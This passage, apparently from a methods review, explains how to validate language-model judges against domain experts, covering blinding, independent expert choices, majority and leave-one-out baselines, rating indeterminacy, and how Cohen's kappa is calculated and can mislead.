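Much of this improvement may come from ties. Without labels, judges with locked notes declared a tie on 82 to 94 percent of equal pairs, while judges with the ordinary prompt almost never did. Ties are correct for these pairs, but the result doesn't show whether locked notes help a judge find a real difference. Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals. They consider resistance to irrelevant labels necessary but not sufficient for a reliable explanation.

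### Whether experts find the reasons sound

Experts can rate a judge's explanations without testing what caused its verdicts. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance*, Thomas, Shum and colleagues (2026) had experts rate explanations this way for questions about the rules for shipping hazardous cargo. Their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning, assessed 90 answers from three models. It scored each from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including factual accuracy, completeness and clarity, and explained every score.

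Two in-house experts then reviewed the same random sample of 100 of these 450 assessments. They gave each score an agreement rating from 1 to 5, and a rating of 4 or 5 counted as accepting the score. They also labelled each explanation as precise, plausible or incorrect.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Kappa between the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the judge's score | 74% | 71% | 0.79 |
| Called the explanation precise | 73% | 78% | 0.12 |

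The kappa of 0.79 uses the full five-point ratings and gives partial credit for near matches. The experts largely agreed about which scores were good, but their labels for whether the explanations were precise matched only slightly more often than chance, in 66 percent of cases compared with an expected 61 percent or so.

The percentages also imply that the number of explanations that both experts called precise was between 59 and 66 of the 100. If they had chosen independently, we would expect about 57. Each expert approved of roughly three quarters of the explanations, but the study gives little basis for saying which ones were good. The boundary between "precise" and "plausible" may have been unclear.

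Thomas and colleagues conclude that the results support the judge's reliability. That conclusion seems too strong for the benchmark itself, where the judge classified answers as correct, partly correct or incorrect instead of scoring five qualities. The experts also saw the judge's scores before giving their ratings, which may have influenced them.

On the lease question, an accountant can confirm every claim in the judge's explanation and agree that it gives a good reason to prefer A. But the accountant can't tell from the explanation whether the judge would have chosen differently if B had been shorter or had no table. The accountant would also have to read both answers to check whether the explanation omits another error.

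Checking individual claims isn't always enough to judge an explanation. Suppose a judge picks B and writes, "B correctly calculates the annual rental as 10,500, which matches the reference." Both claims are true, because the reference answer contains that figure as a step. The explanation is plausible, but the verdict is wrong, and an accountant would notice only by also comparing B's final expense with the reference.

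### Using the reasons to find mistakes

That faulty explanation is still useful because it suggests that the judge treated a step in the reference as the final answer. Researchers could put the final expense on a separate line of the prompt and run the judge again. If it then picks A on this and similar questions, that confusion probably caused the error.

An explanation can also reveal a trade-off that the criteria don't resolve, for example if it lists B's expense as wrong but gives B's completeness as the reason for choosing it. If the explanation favours A but the verdict names B, the judge may have confused the labels. Zhang, Li and colleagues used a second model to check whether explanations supported their verdicts. Researchers could use the same method to select replies for a person to review.

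The judge's explanations are worth reading for a sample of the verdicts that match the experts' as well as for the disagreements. A judge can pick the right answer while misreading the reference, and the same mistake may produce a wrong verdict on another question.

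## Testing the judge against domain experts

A judge's explanations can reveal particular mistakes, but they can't show how often the judge picks the answer that an expert would pick. To measure that, researchers have experts choose between the same pairs of answers. A sound study has five steps:

1. Draw a sample of pairs, including some in which the two answers are close.
2. Remove the names of the systems that wrote the answers, shuffle the order and hide the judge's verdict.
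3. Give the experts the same instructions, criteria and options as the judge.
4. Have at least two experts judge each pair alone, and record their choices before they discuss anything.
5. Calculate how well the experts agree with one another, which is the expert baseline, and how well the judge agrees with each of them.

### Which pairs and which experts

The mix of clear and close pairs can change measured agreement more than the choice of judge does. Suppose a judge agrees with an accountant on 95 percent of clear pairs and 65 percent of close ones. Their overall agreement is 89 percent if 80 percent of the sample is clear, but 71 percent if only 20 percent is. Researchers can include extra close pairs to have enough to study, but they should then report the two groups separately or weight them to match the mix in actual use.

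A judge's agreement with humans can depend heavily on the items it judges. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 134 studies, includes one in which Claude Opus 4.6 checked medical concepts and agreed with human annotators at a kappa of 0.78. On altered versions of the concepts, kappa fell to 0.24.

The number of pairs also limits what a study can show. With 100 pairs and 80 percent agreement, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, and halving it takes 400 pairs. Adding experts doesn't make up for a lack of pairs. For *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) recruited 50 people with graduate degrees and a background in computer science or AI to check a GPT-5.5 judge that compares AI-written research reports. Each person compared one of only ten pairs. The judge agreed with individual experts 68 percent of the time, with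 a 95 percent confidence interval from 54 to 80 percent. It matched the experts' majority choice on eight of the ten pairs. A judge that guessed at random would match at least eight about one time in 18.

The choice of human raters also matters. In *A Multiagent Summarization and Auto-Evaluation Framework for Medical Text*, Chen, Wen and Zulkernine (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo choose between two summaries of a medical text, one by Llama 2 70B and one by GPT-3.5. Four medical experts judged the same 246 pairs, and everyone could call a tie. Two people without medical training also judged the pairs from the three simpler datasets and agreed on a joint verdict for each.

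On those datasets, the judge agreed with the untrained pair 64 percent of the time and with the experts' majority 51 percent of the time. The untrained pair agreed with the experts' majority only 38 percent of the time. When the judge and the untrained raters both disagreed with the experts, they were often responding to fluency or surface detail, whereas the experts put clinical accuracy first. The confidence intervals for the judge's two figures overlap, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But using only untrained raters would have made this judge look better than it was.

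*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach* (Szymanski et al., 2025) compared language-model judges with registered dietitians and clinical psychologists, who chose between pairs of answers in their own fields. The experts agreed with the judges' overall preferences 68 percent of the time in dietetics and 64 percent in mental health. Zheng and colleagues found 85 percent agreement on general questions when ties were excluded, but the two studies also differ in ways other than the raters' expertise.

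### Giving the experts the judge's task

If the experts and the judge have different instructions, some of their disagreement will come from that difference. Chen, Wen and Zulkernine gave the judge four criteria: coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. They mention the same four in the experts' written guidelines, but elsewhere they say the experts chose by clinical accuracy, completeness and clarity. The judge's final prompt also defined each criterion in detail and told the judge to look for invented facts. An expert with a shorter guideline could reasonably have weighed the criteria differently.

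Training the raters also affects the results. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) compared 54 judge models with professionals who graded answers against a reference. The annotators first studied model examples, then completed a pilot of 350 tasks in which they needed 80 percent accuracy to continue. This is a good way to remove careless errors, but it also means that the expert baseline describes people who have learned to apply one set of guidelines. Untrained specialists would probably agree less.

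If the judge gets the reference answer, the experts normally should too. Sharing it may account for some of the agreement between the experts and the judge, as it may in Krumdick and colleagues' study.

Hiding the systems' names keeps the experts from favouring a model they admire. Shuffling the order of the answers guards against position bias, which people can have too. Artiles and colleagues took both precautions, as did Chen, Wen and Zulkernine.

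In a hospital or company, the judge can also run on real cases while its verdicts stay hidden from the staff. Li and colleagues describe this "silent mode" as a useful step between tests on old cases and actual use, since those tests may miss problems that arise in daily work.

### Choosing independently or approving a verdict

In some studies, such as the dangerous-goods study, experts see the judge's verdict and say whether they accept it. This is faster, but it gives the experts an easier task. An accountant who sees "A is more correct" only has to find nothing wrong with that verdict, but would have to work out the expense if shown only the two answers.

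Seeing the judge's verdict can also change the expert's mind. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment with 410 annotators and over 7,000 annotations on subjective tasks. Annotators who saw a label suggested by a language model often adopted it, which significantly changed the distribution of labels compared with people who worked without suggestions. Language models also scored significantly higher when evaluated against the assisted labels. The annotators were crowdworkers, and experts may resist suggestions better, especially when the answer depends on a calculation.

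Even moderate deference to the judge would raise measured agreement substantially. Suppose an accountant working alone would agree with the judge on 70 of 100 pairs. If seeing the judge's verdicts changes the accountant's mind on a third of the other 30, agreement rises to 80 percent, although the judge hasn't improved. The expert baseline rises as well, because the same verdicts move every expert toward the same answers.

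*PRBench*, a set of legal and financial tasks by Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), reports two tests of agreement between experts. In the first, experts wrote the criteria for marking each answer, and an independent expert then marked each criterion as "agree" or "disagree". These reviewers agreed with 93.9 percent of the criteria. In the second, two experts decided independently whether each criterion was present in an answer, and their kappa was only 0.589. The two figures use different measures and concern different questions, so the gap doesn't show how much agreement rises when experts review someone else's work instead of judging independently. But the first test can't replace the second, because experts can accept a criterion as valid and still disagree about whether an answer meets it.

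Researchers who also want the experts' opinion of the judge's verdict can have each expert choose an answer independently, then show them the verdict and ask whether they would change their choice. Researchers use the first choices to measure agreement with the judge, and the changes show how strongly the verdict influences these experts. An expert may have a good reason to change, for example if the verdict mentions an April start date that an accountant had overlooked.

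Discussion between experts can produce better final labels, but the baseline for how well they agree has to come from the choices they made before the discussion, as it did in Reese and colleagues' study. The two untrained raters in the medical summary study recorded only a joint verdict, so their agreement with each other is unknown.

### One expert, any expert or the majority

When experts disagree, researchers have to decide which of the experts' choices the judge should match. In the medical summary study, the results depend heavily on this decision. All four figures below describe the same judge and the same experts.

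| What the judge has to match | GPT-4 Turbo's raw agreement |
|---|---|
| At least one of the four experts | 83.1% |
| The majority verdict of all four | 51.6% |
| The majority verdict of three, averaged over the four possible groups | 47.0% |
| One particular expert | 36.7% to 50.5% |

The first figure appears in the study's abstract, and Li and colleagues cite its fall to about half as a warning that agreement depends on the standard. A judge could score high by the first measure by guessing. If four experts each picked one of the three possible verdicts at random, any given verdict would match at least one of theirs with probability 1 − (2/3)⁴, or about 80 percent.

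The real experts agreed more often than that, so their choices covered fewer of the three verdicts. All four agreed on 19 percent of pairs, where a random guess would match them one time in three. Exactly three agreed on another 35 percent, where a guess would match at least one expert two times in three. On the rest, the experts gave two or three different verdicts. A judge that guessed at random would therefore have matched at least one expert on 60 to 76 percent of all pairs. GPT-4 Turbo did so on 83 percent, which is only 7 to 23 percentage points better than guessing.

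The majority figure has a similar weakness. The experts' majority verdict was a tie on about 49 percent of pairs, because the team also counted an even split as a tie. A judge that always answered "tie" would have agreed with the majority almost as often as GPT-4 Turbo did (51.6 percent).

Chen, Wen and Zulkernine also looked at the 42 pairs on which the judge matched none of the experts. In 35 of them, the judge called a tie while each expert picked a winner, and in 12 of those the experts were evenly split. In the other seven, the judge preferred a summary that no expert preferred, and they found that it had often overlooked subtle clinical differences. Those seven are the most worrying, but an agreement figure counts all 42 equally.

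### Why an average is easier to match

A majority verdict is usually easier for the judge to match than one expert's choice because the other experts can outvote an individual's errors. If each accountant picks the better-supported answer on 70 percent of pairs, their errors are independent and there are no ties, a majority of five accountants picks that answer on 84 percent of pairs.

| Who the judge is compared with | Judge that always picks the better-supported answer | Judge that picks it 90% of the time |
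|---|---|---|
| One accountant | 70% | 66% |
| The majority of five accountants | 84% | 77% |

Two of these accountants agree with each other on 58 percent of pairs. They both pick the better-supported answer on 49 percent and both miss it on 9 percent. Both judges therefore agree with an individual accountant more often than another accountant does. The figures from Artiles and colleagues fit this pattern closely. Their experts agreed with each other 58 percent of the time, and the judge agreed with an expert 68 percent of the time.

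A judge may beat the expert baseline because it makes fewer random errors, not because it has more expertise. Averaging the experts' verdicts also doesn't remove biases they share. If most of the accountants prefer long answers and the judge does too, that shared preference will raise the judge's agreement with the majority verdict.

A fair comparison holds the judge and the expert to the same standard, so researchers can leave out one expert at a time and compare both that expert and the judge with the remaining experts. In the medical summary study, the left-out expert agreed with the majority of the other three on 45.1 percent of pairs on average, and GPT-4 Turbo agreed with that majority on 47.0 percent.

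In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2026), seven physicians decided whether AI-written hospital discharge summaries contained certain key facts, with 90 decisions for each of two summary-writing systems. A jury of ten language models made the same decisions by majority vote. For the first system, the jury agreed with the majority of all seven physicians at a kappa of 0.81. A single physician agreed with the majority of the other six at an average kappa of 0.67.

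This comparison favours the jury in two ways. The jury is measured against an average of seven physicians, while the single physician is measured against an average of six. The jury also averages ten models, and it did better than any of them alone, so the averaging evidently helped. The result supports using a jury in place of one physician for this task, but it doesn't show that a single model would do as well.

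### What the experts achieve with one another

An agreement figure is hard to interpret without a baseline. The table puts the two side by side for six studies.

| Study and task | Measure | Experts with one another | Judge with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akyürek and colleagues, criteria for legal and financial answers | Kappa | 0.589 | 0.603 (o4-mini) |
| Han and colleagues, answers graded against a reference | Kappa | 0.801 | 0.813 (best judge), 0.720 (GPT-5 chat) |
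| Grolleau and colleagues, facts in discharge summaries | Kappa with a majority | 0.67 | 0.81 (ten-model jury) |
| Chen, Wen and Zulkernine, pairs of medical summaries | Raw agreement with a majority of three | 45% | 47% |
| Artiles and colleagues, pairs of research reports | Raw agreement | 58% | 68% |
| Patwardhan and colleagues (GDPval), pairs of professional work | Raw agreement | 71% | 66% |

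Only the last three rows concern pairwise selection. The others use single grading.

GPT-5 chat's kappa of 0.72 is higher than o4-mini's 0.603, but o4-mini agrees with experts about as well as they agree with each other, while GPT-5 chat falls clearly short of that standard. In the healthcare review, the kappas that Li and colleagues compare for ten studies range from 0.59 to 0.88, with a median of 0.78. Without knowing how well the experts in each study agreed with each other, one can't tell whether 0.59 reflects a weak judge or a task on which specialists differ.

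A judge can also match the experts' level of agreement with each other when that level is very low. In the medical summary study, the average kappa between pairs of experts ranged from 0.04 to 0.24 across the five datasets, which is close to chance. The team accurately concludes that GPT-4 Turbo approaches human consistency, but matching such low agreement is weak evidence that the judge can recognise a better summary.

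In PRBench, the experts and the judges marked answers by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 101 tasks. GPT-4.1 reached a kappa of 0.605 and Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 0.535. On macro F1, which gives equal weight to "present" and "absent", the experts scored 0.813 and o4-mini scored 0.801. This suggests that o4-mini and an expert are about equally good at predicting another expert's marks. Akyürek and colleagues chose o4-mini because it costs less.

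*Judge's Verdict* has the largest comparison, with 1,994 answers and three annotators for each. Han and colleagues measured how many standard deviations each judge's kappa was from the human average. They call the 23 judges within one standard deviation "human-like" and the four that were further above the average "super-consistent". But three annotators form only three pairs, so the standard deviation comes from three numbers. The four super-consistent judges had kappas of 0.804 to 0.813, at most 0.012 above the human average, which is too small a difference to support a separate category.

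Han and colleagues suggest that the highest-scoring judges may either identify the right grade more reliably than any one person or ignore subtleties that people legitimately disagree about. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations for the high scores.

Newer models did not always agree better with the experts. GPT-5 chat had a lower kappa than Llama 3 70B, a much older model that scored 0.811. Strictness could be one reason, because a judge that ranks answers as people do but grades them more harshly will have a lower kappa. This ranking of judges may not carry over to pairwise selection, where harshness matters less.

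Among the three pairwise studies, the judge falls below the baseline only in GDPval, by five percentage points. The simple model above suggests that the real shortfall is larger. If ties are ignored, experts who agree with one another 71 percent of the time each pick the better-supported answer about 82 percent of the time. A judge that always picked that answer would therefore agree with them on about 82 percent of pairs, 16 points more than GDPval's grading model did.

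### How much worse than an expert is acceptable

Researchers may accept a judge that is slightly worse than an expert because it is far cheaper. If so, they need to state in advance how much worse it may be, and then test whether the data rule out a larger shortfall.

Grolleau and colleagues set this margin at a kappa difference of 0.10. For the first system, the jury's kappa was 0.15 higher than the single physician's, with a 95 percent confidence interval of −0.01 to 0.29. The lower end of the interval is well within the margin.

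For the second system, the lead was 0.02, and the interval ran from 0.11 behind, just outside the margin, to 0.15 ahead. The team reports a p-value below 0.001 for both systems, but a rough calculation from the second interval gives about 0.04. The evidence that the jury can replace a physician is therefore much weaker for the second system.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) turned this idea into a general procedure in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. It needs at least three human annotators. With three accountants and 100 pairs, it would work as follows:

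1. Set one accountant aside.
2. On each pair, check whether the judge or that accountant agrees better with the other two. They can also do equally well.
3. Calculate the share of pairs on which the judge does at least as well as the accountant, and the share on which the accountant does at least as well as the judge.
4. Test whether the judge's share falls short by less than a fixed allowance.
5. Repeat this for each accountant, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

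Suppose that, out of 100 pairs, the judge and the first accountant do equally well on 70, the judge does better on 12 and the accountant does better on 18. The judge then does at least as well as the accountant on 82 percent of pairs, and the accountant does at least as well as the judge on 88 percent, so the judge's shortfall is 6 points. With this many pairs, we can rule out a shortfall of more than about 15 points.

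Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 20 points when the annotators are experts, because expert work is expensive, and 10 points when they are crowdworkers. On the same data, this judge would pass with an allowance of 20 points and fail with one of 10. A pass means that the judge is not worse than an expert by more than the allowance, so readers need to know the allowance to interpret the result.

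The test has the advantage of comparing the judge and the left-out expert on the same pairs and against the same remaining experts. It also works with few experts, which suits fields where specialists are hard to recruit. But it relies on the remaining experts as the standard, so if they hardly agree, as in the medical summary study, the left-out expert will do badly too, and a poor judge can pass.

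### When more than one verdict is defensible

Some comparisons have no single best verdict, so disagreement between experts isn't always noise, as we have treated it so far. Suppose both lease answers give the right expense, but one is brief and the other explains the rule. An accountant might accept either as the better answer, depending on whether the reader wants a figure or an explanation. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) calls this rating indeterminacy.

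*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same work, shows how forced choice, in which each rater has to give one verdict, can lead researchers to choose the wrong judge when more than one verdict is reasonable. Most studies use forced choice. The alternative is a response set, in which the rater marks every reasonable verdict. The difference matters when people and judges resolve the same doubt differently, as in this invented example with two correct lease answers.

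| Rater | Verdicts the rater finds reasonable | Verdict under forced choice |
|---|---|---|
| Accountants | Brief answer or full answer | Brief answer |
| Judge X | Brief answer or full answer | Full answer |
| Judge Y | Brief answer only | Brief answer |

Under forced choice, judge Y agrees with the accountants and judge X doesn't, but the response sets show the opposite. Judge X's response set matches the accountants', and it differs only in which answer it tends to pick when it must choose one. Judge Y rejects an answer that the accountants find acceptable. Forced choices alone can't reveal this, however many accountants take part.

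A tie option solves only part of the problem, because "tie" means the answers are equally good, but the accountants may think each answer is clearly better for a different reader. Pan and colleagues' pairs with conflicting criteria raise the same difficulty.

Guerdan and colleagues tested the effect on a dataset of online comments that people had rated for toxicity. They used five models from around 2024 as judges and looked for the one whose decisions about which comments to block would best match people's decisions. The dataset contains only forced choices, so the team had to assume how often someone who had chosen "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic".

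When they assumed that this happened up to 20 percent of the time, the usual method picked the best judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At 30 percent, it still picked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which now made the same decision as people on 55 percent of comments, compared with 84 percent for Mistral Small. The paper's headline result, that the usual method can select a judge that performs 34 percent worse, comes from this comparison. It shows that the problem can be serious, but the size of the problem depends on the assumed rate, which nobody measured. The judges also graded comments one at a time, so the figure may not apply to choosing between two answers.

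The remedy takes fairly little work. Researchers can add an option such as "either choice is defensible", or have the experts mark every verdict they would accept. In the team's simulations, one rating per item with a complete set of options was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings per item with an incomplete set.

It's best to collect response sets from the judge as well and compare them with the experts' sets. Checking only whether the judge's single verdict is among those the experts accept makes the test easier, as does counting a match with any one expert as correct. When the experts accept two of three possible verdicts, a judge that guesses at random will be counted as right two-thirds of the time.

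## How Cohen's kappa is calculated and what moves it

Raw agreement can be high even when a judge's choices don't depend on the answers. If an accountant prefers system X on 90 percent of questions, a judge that always picks X agrees with the accountant 90 percent of the time. *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales* (Cohen, 1960) proposed kappa, a measure that subtracts this kind of agreement.

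### From a table of choices to kappa

When a judge and an expert each choose between systems X and Y, four counts describe the result.

| | Expert picks X | Expert picks Y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge picks X | a | b | a + b |
| Judge picks Y | c | d | c + d |
| Total | a + c | b + d | n |

The raw agreement p_o is the share of pairs on which both make the same choice:

p_o = (a + d) / n

The expected agreement p_e comes from the totals. The judge picks X on a share (a + b)/n of pairs and the expert on a share (a + c)/n. If their choices were unrelated, both would pick X on the product of those shares. The same reasoning applies to Y, so:

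p_e = [(a + b)(a + c) + (c + d)(b + d)] / n²

The most agreement the two could reach above this level is 1 − p_e, and they actually reach p_o − p_e. Kappa is the second amount divided by the first:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Kappa is negative if the two raters agree less often than expected. The formula doesn't assume that anyone guesses, only compares the raters with an imaginary pair who pick X and Y at the same rates as they do, but independently of each other.

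Suppose the judge and the expert compare X and Y on 200 questions.

| | Expert picks X | Expert picks Y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge picks X | 170 | 10 | 180 |
| Judge picks Y | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 180 | 20 | 200 |

- Raw agreement is (170 + 10)/200 = 0.90.
- Expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.
- Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

### The same choices under different labels

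The researchers could instead record whether each rater chose the first or the second answer. Suppose they shuffled the answers so that X came first in exactly half of each group of pairs. The 170 pairs on which both raters chose X then become 85 on which both chose the first answer and 85 on which both chose the second. The other groups split in the same way.

| | Expert picks first | Expert picks second | Total |
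|---|---|---|---|
| Judge picks first | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Judge picks second | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

Raw agreement is still 0.90, but expected agreement falls to 0.50 and kappa rises to 0.80. Nobody has changed a single choice.

With position labels, kappa measures how much more often the judge picks the expert's answer than a coin toss would. With system labels, it measures how well the judge distinguishes the questions on which Y is better from those on which X is better. The kappa with system labels is much lower because the judge picked Y on only 10 of the 20 questions on which the expert preferred Y.

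A judge that always picks system X also agrees with the expert on 180 of the 200 pairs, but its kappa is 0.80 with position labels and 0 with system labels. A judge could still do this with the systems' names hidden, because it may recognise X's answers by their length or layout.

System labels are therefore better for checking a judge that will choose between two systems' answers question by question. Position labels suit studies that pool answers from many systems and so have no fixed X and Y. If the judge runs in both orders, the researchers can randomly label the two answers A and B, which has the same effect.

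When the two labels are assigned to the answers at random, the expert uses each about half the time. Expected agreement is then 0.5, however often the judge picks each label, and the formula becomes κ = 2p_o − 1, which is raw agreement on a different scale. The 88 matches out of 100 in the earlier lease example would give a kappa of 0.76.

### When every correct answer comes first

The standard loading program for RewardBench, one of the three benchmarks in the study by Norman and colleagues, puts every preferred answer in position A. If nobody shuffles the answers, kappa is 0 however good the judge is.

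The reference label is always A, so the judge is right exactly when it picks A. If q is the share of pairs on which it picks A, then p_o = q. The expected agreement is 1 × q + 0 × (1 − q), which is also q. The numerator of kappa is therefore q − q = 0, and kappa is 0 whenever q is below 1. If the judge is right every time, q is 1, the denominator 1 − q is also 0, and kappa is undefined.

Labels like these can't distinguish an accurate judge from one that picks A regardless of what the answers say. After Norman and colleagues randomised the order, their 21 judges had kappas between 0.616 and 0.898. Labelling each answer "correct" or "incorrect" instead of "first" or "second" would cause the same problem, because the reference choice would again always have the same label.

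### Raw agreement and kappa on MT-Bench

On MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro's raw agreement with people was 0.849, and its kappa was 0.511. The other judges had similar gaps, of up to 41 percentage points. Norman and colleagues call the gap "kappa deflation" and attribute it to the correction for chance.

That explanation doesn't fit the numbers. They put the expected agreement at about one third, because MT-Bench has three roughly balanced labels: A, B and tie. A raw agreement of 0.849 would then give:

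κ = (0.849 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.77

The chance correction alone would reduce an observed agreement of 0.849 to a kappa of 0.511 only if expected agreement were 0.69, which is far too high for balanced labels.

The likely reason is that the two figures cover different pairs. The raw figure leaves out every pair that people called a tie. The paper doesn't state outright that kappa includes those pairs, but it apparently does, since an expected agreement of one third only makes sense with three labels and the paper lists all 2,391 comparisons in that format.

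Working backwards from a kappa of 0.511 gives the raw agreement with ties included:

p_o = 0.333 + 0.511 × 0.667 = 0.67

Ties would then account for about 17 points of the 34-point gap, and the correction for chance would account for the rest. This estimate depends on how often the judge returned ties, which the paper doesn't report. If the judge never returned a tie, expected agreement would be about 0.42 and ties would account for roughly 13 points.

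The estimate of 0.67 is plausible because GPT-4's agreement fell by almost the same amount, from 85 to 66 percent, when Zheng and colleagues included ties.

The paper also states that balanced labels raise the expected agreement, but they lower it. Two labels used equally often give 0.50, while a 90–10 split gives 0.82. Rearranging the formula shows what the gap between raw agreement and kappa depends on when both cover the same pairs:

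p_o − κ = (1 − p_o) × p_e / (1 − p_e)

With two balanced labels, the gap between percent agreement and kappa equals the share of pairs on which the raters disagree. On RewardBench, the judges disagreed with the reference on about 9 percent of pairs, which explains most of the much smaller average gap of about 10 points.

Raw agreement and kappa don't seem to match on JudgeBench either. Gemini 3.1 Pro has a higher raw agreement than Claude Opus 4.6 (0.964 against 0.956) but a lower kappa (0.841 against 0.875). With agreement this high and the same reference labels, that can't happen if both figures cover the same verdicts, so the raw figure may leave out some of the judges' replies.

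Kappa can still be reported despite these issues. But when raw agreement excludes ties and kappa includes them, the two figures differ partly because they cover different pairs. A reader who compares them will wrongly attribute the whole difference to kappa's correction for chance agreement.

### The same judge on different benchmarks

The kappas of a single judge differ widely between the three benchmarks.

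| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 | 0.841 | 0.898 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 | 0.875 | 0.879 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.486 | 0.545 | 0.826 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 | 0.283 | 0.769 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.457 | 0.606 | 0.879 |
| GPT-4o | 0.451 | 0.309 | 0.745 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.430 | 0.715 | 0.834 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.406 | 0.289 | 0.616 |
| Range for all 21 judges | 0.376 to 0.511 | 0.271 to 0.875 | 0.616 to 0.898 |

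Claude Opus 4.6 is no worse at judging on MT-Bench. The labels there record people's preferences, which differ from person to person. In Zheng and colleagues' study, two people agreed on 63 percent of MT-Bench pairs with ties included. With an expected agreement of one third, that gives a kappa of about 0.45, which is near the middle of the judges' range, and a judge can hardly be expected to score much higher.

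The order of the judges changes too. Llama 3.3 70B falls from 5th of 21 on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rises from 17th to 5th. Part of this is noise, because neighbouring judges on MT-Bench are only about 0.007 apart on average and each kappa has a margin of error of about 0.03.

But noise can't explain the range on JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B has a margin of error of about 0.1 there, and Claude Opus 4.6 is almost 0.6 ahead of it. Norman and colleagues recommend testing a judge on at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness. Someone who needs a judge for accounting questions would learn more from a sample of real accounting questions than from either benchmark.

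### High agreement with a low kappa

Feinstein and Cicchetti (1990), in *High agreement but low Kappa*, described cases in which two raters agree on most items but have a kappa near zero. This happens when both raters use one label most of the time.

In an extreme example, Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (*From Judgments to Issues*, 2026) used DeepSeek V3 to split Italian tax-court rulings into separate legal issues and summarise each one. Two experts with PhDs in tax law then scored the results from 1 to 5. The kappas measure agreement between the two experts, since no model judge took part.

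The experts gave the same score for the form of the summaries, meaning their readability and legal language, on 78.6 percent of 28 issues, but kappa was −0.11. The published averages and agreement rates imply the following table.

| | Expert 2 gives 5 | Expert 2 gives 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 gives 5 | 22 | 2 | 24 |
| Expert 1 gives 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 26 | 2 | 28 |

Raw agreement is 22/28 = 0.786. Expected agreement is (24 × 26 + 4 × 2)/28² = 0.806, because two people who almost always give a 5 will usually match by chance. The experts agreed slightly less often than that, so kappa is slightly negative.

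The result depends on very little data. If the experts had both given a 4 to just one summary, with the totals unchanged, kappa would have been 0.26. On another quality, the stated outcome of the issue, both experts gave every issue a 5, so they agreed completely and kappa was undefined. On whether the issue was phrased at the right level of generality, they gave the same score only 64.3 percent of the time, but their scores varied more, and kappa, with partial credit for near matches, was 0.40.

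Piccioli and colleagues conclude that kappa is uninformative here and rely instead on Gwet's AC2, which is 0.98 for the form of the summaries. They are right that a kappa of −0.11 doesn't mean the experts disagreed about the summaries' quality, because both thought nearly all of them were very good.

However, the high AC2 doesn't show that the experts would agree on which summaries are badly written, because the sample contained hardly any bad ones. To test that, the researchers would have to add weaker summaries, since a different coefficient can't make up for the missing examples.

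Skewed labels also explain an earlier result from Rao and Callison-Burch. Their two judges agreed on 77 percent of the core findings in the best system's reports, but their kappa was only 0.31. Those figures imply an expected agreement of about two thirds, which would fit a strong system whose reports contained most of the core findings.

A second problem arises when the two raters use the labels at different rates. Suppose an expert compares systems X and Y on 100 questions and picks X on 70. Two judges each agree with the expert on 70 of the 100 questions.

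| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pick X | 55 | 40 |
| Both pick Y | 15 | 30 |
| Only the expert picks X | 15 | 30 |
| Only the judge picks X | 15 | 0 |
| Questions on which the judge picks X | 70 | 40 |
| Expected agreement | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Kappa | 0.29 | 0.44 |

Judge 2 has the higher kappa although it picks X far less often than the expert does. This makes some sense because judge 2 picks Y on every question where the expert prefers Y. But it would wrongly rank Y above X overall, while judge 1 would get the ranking right. Researchers who want to rank systems should therefore also compare the win rates directly.

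### Partial credit for near misses

Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement alike, so a 4 against a 5 counts as much as a 1 against a 5. Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, added a penalty that can differ between disagreements:

κ_w = 1 − (average penalty observed) / (average penalty expected)

The expected penalty is again calculated as if the raters kept their own label frequencies but chose independently. With quadratic weights, the penalty for labels i and j on a scale of k levels is (i − j)²/(k − 1)². On a five-level scale, the penalty is 1/16 for a difference of one level, 1/4 for two levels and 1 for four levels.

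*RECITE* (Ro and Abbasi-Asl, 2026) reports both kinds of kappa for one judge. The paper's system rewrites the rules on who may join a clinical trial, using evidence from documents such as amended trial protocols. The judge, GPT-4o, compared each rewrite with the version the trial had adopted. It scored how closely the two matched from 0 to 4 and gave a separate yes-or-no rating of whether the rewrite was acceptable.

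Ten experts rated 160 cases, which gave 200 ratings to compare with the judge's. On the five-level scale, the judge's quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.694 (standard deviation 0.096), and the experts' kappas with one another ranged from 0.531 to 0.823. On the yes-or-no question, the judge's kappa was 0.292 (standard deviation 0.286).

Ro and Abbasi-Asl explain that a yes-or-no verdict discards information about partial agreement, and they use the five-level score as their main measure. There are at least two other possible reasons for the difference:

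- The yes-or-no labels are skewed. In the main benchmark, the judge accepted at most 38 percent of any model's rewrites, and usually far fewer.
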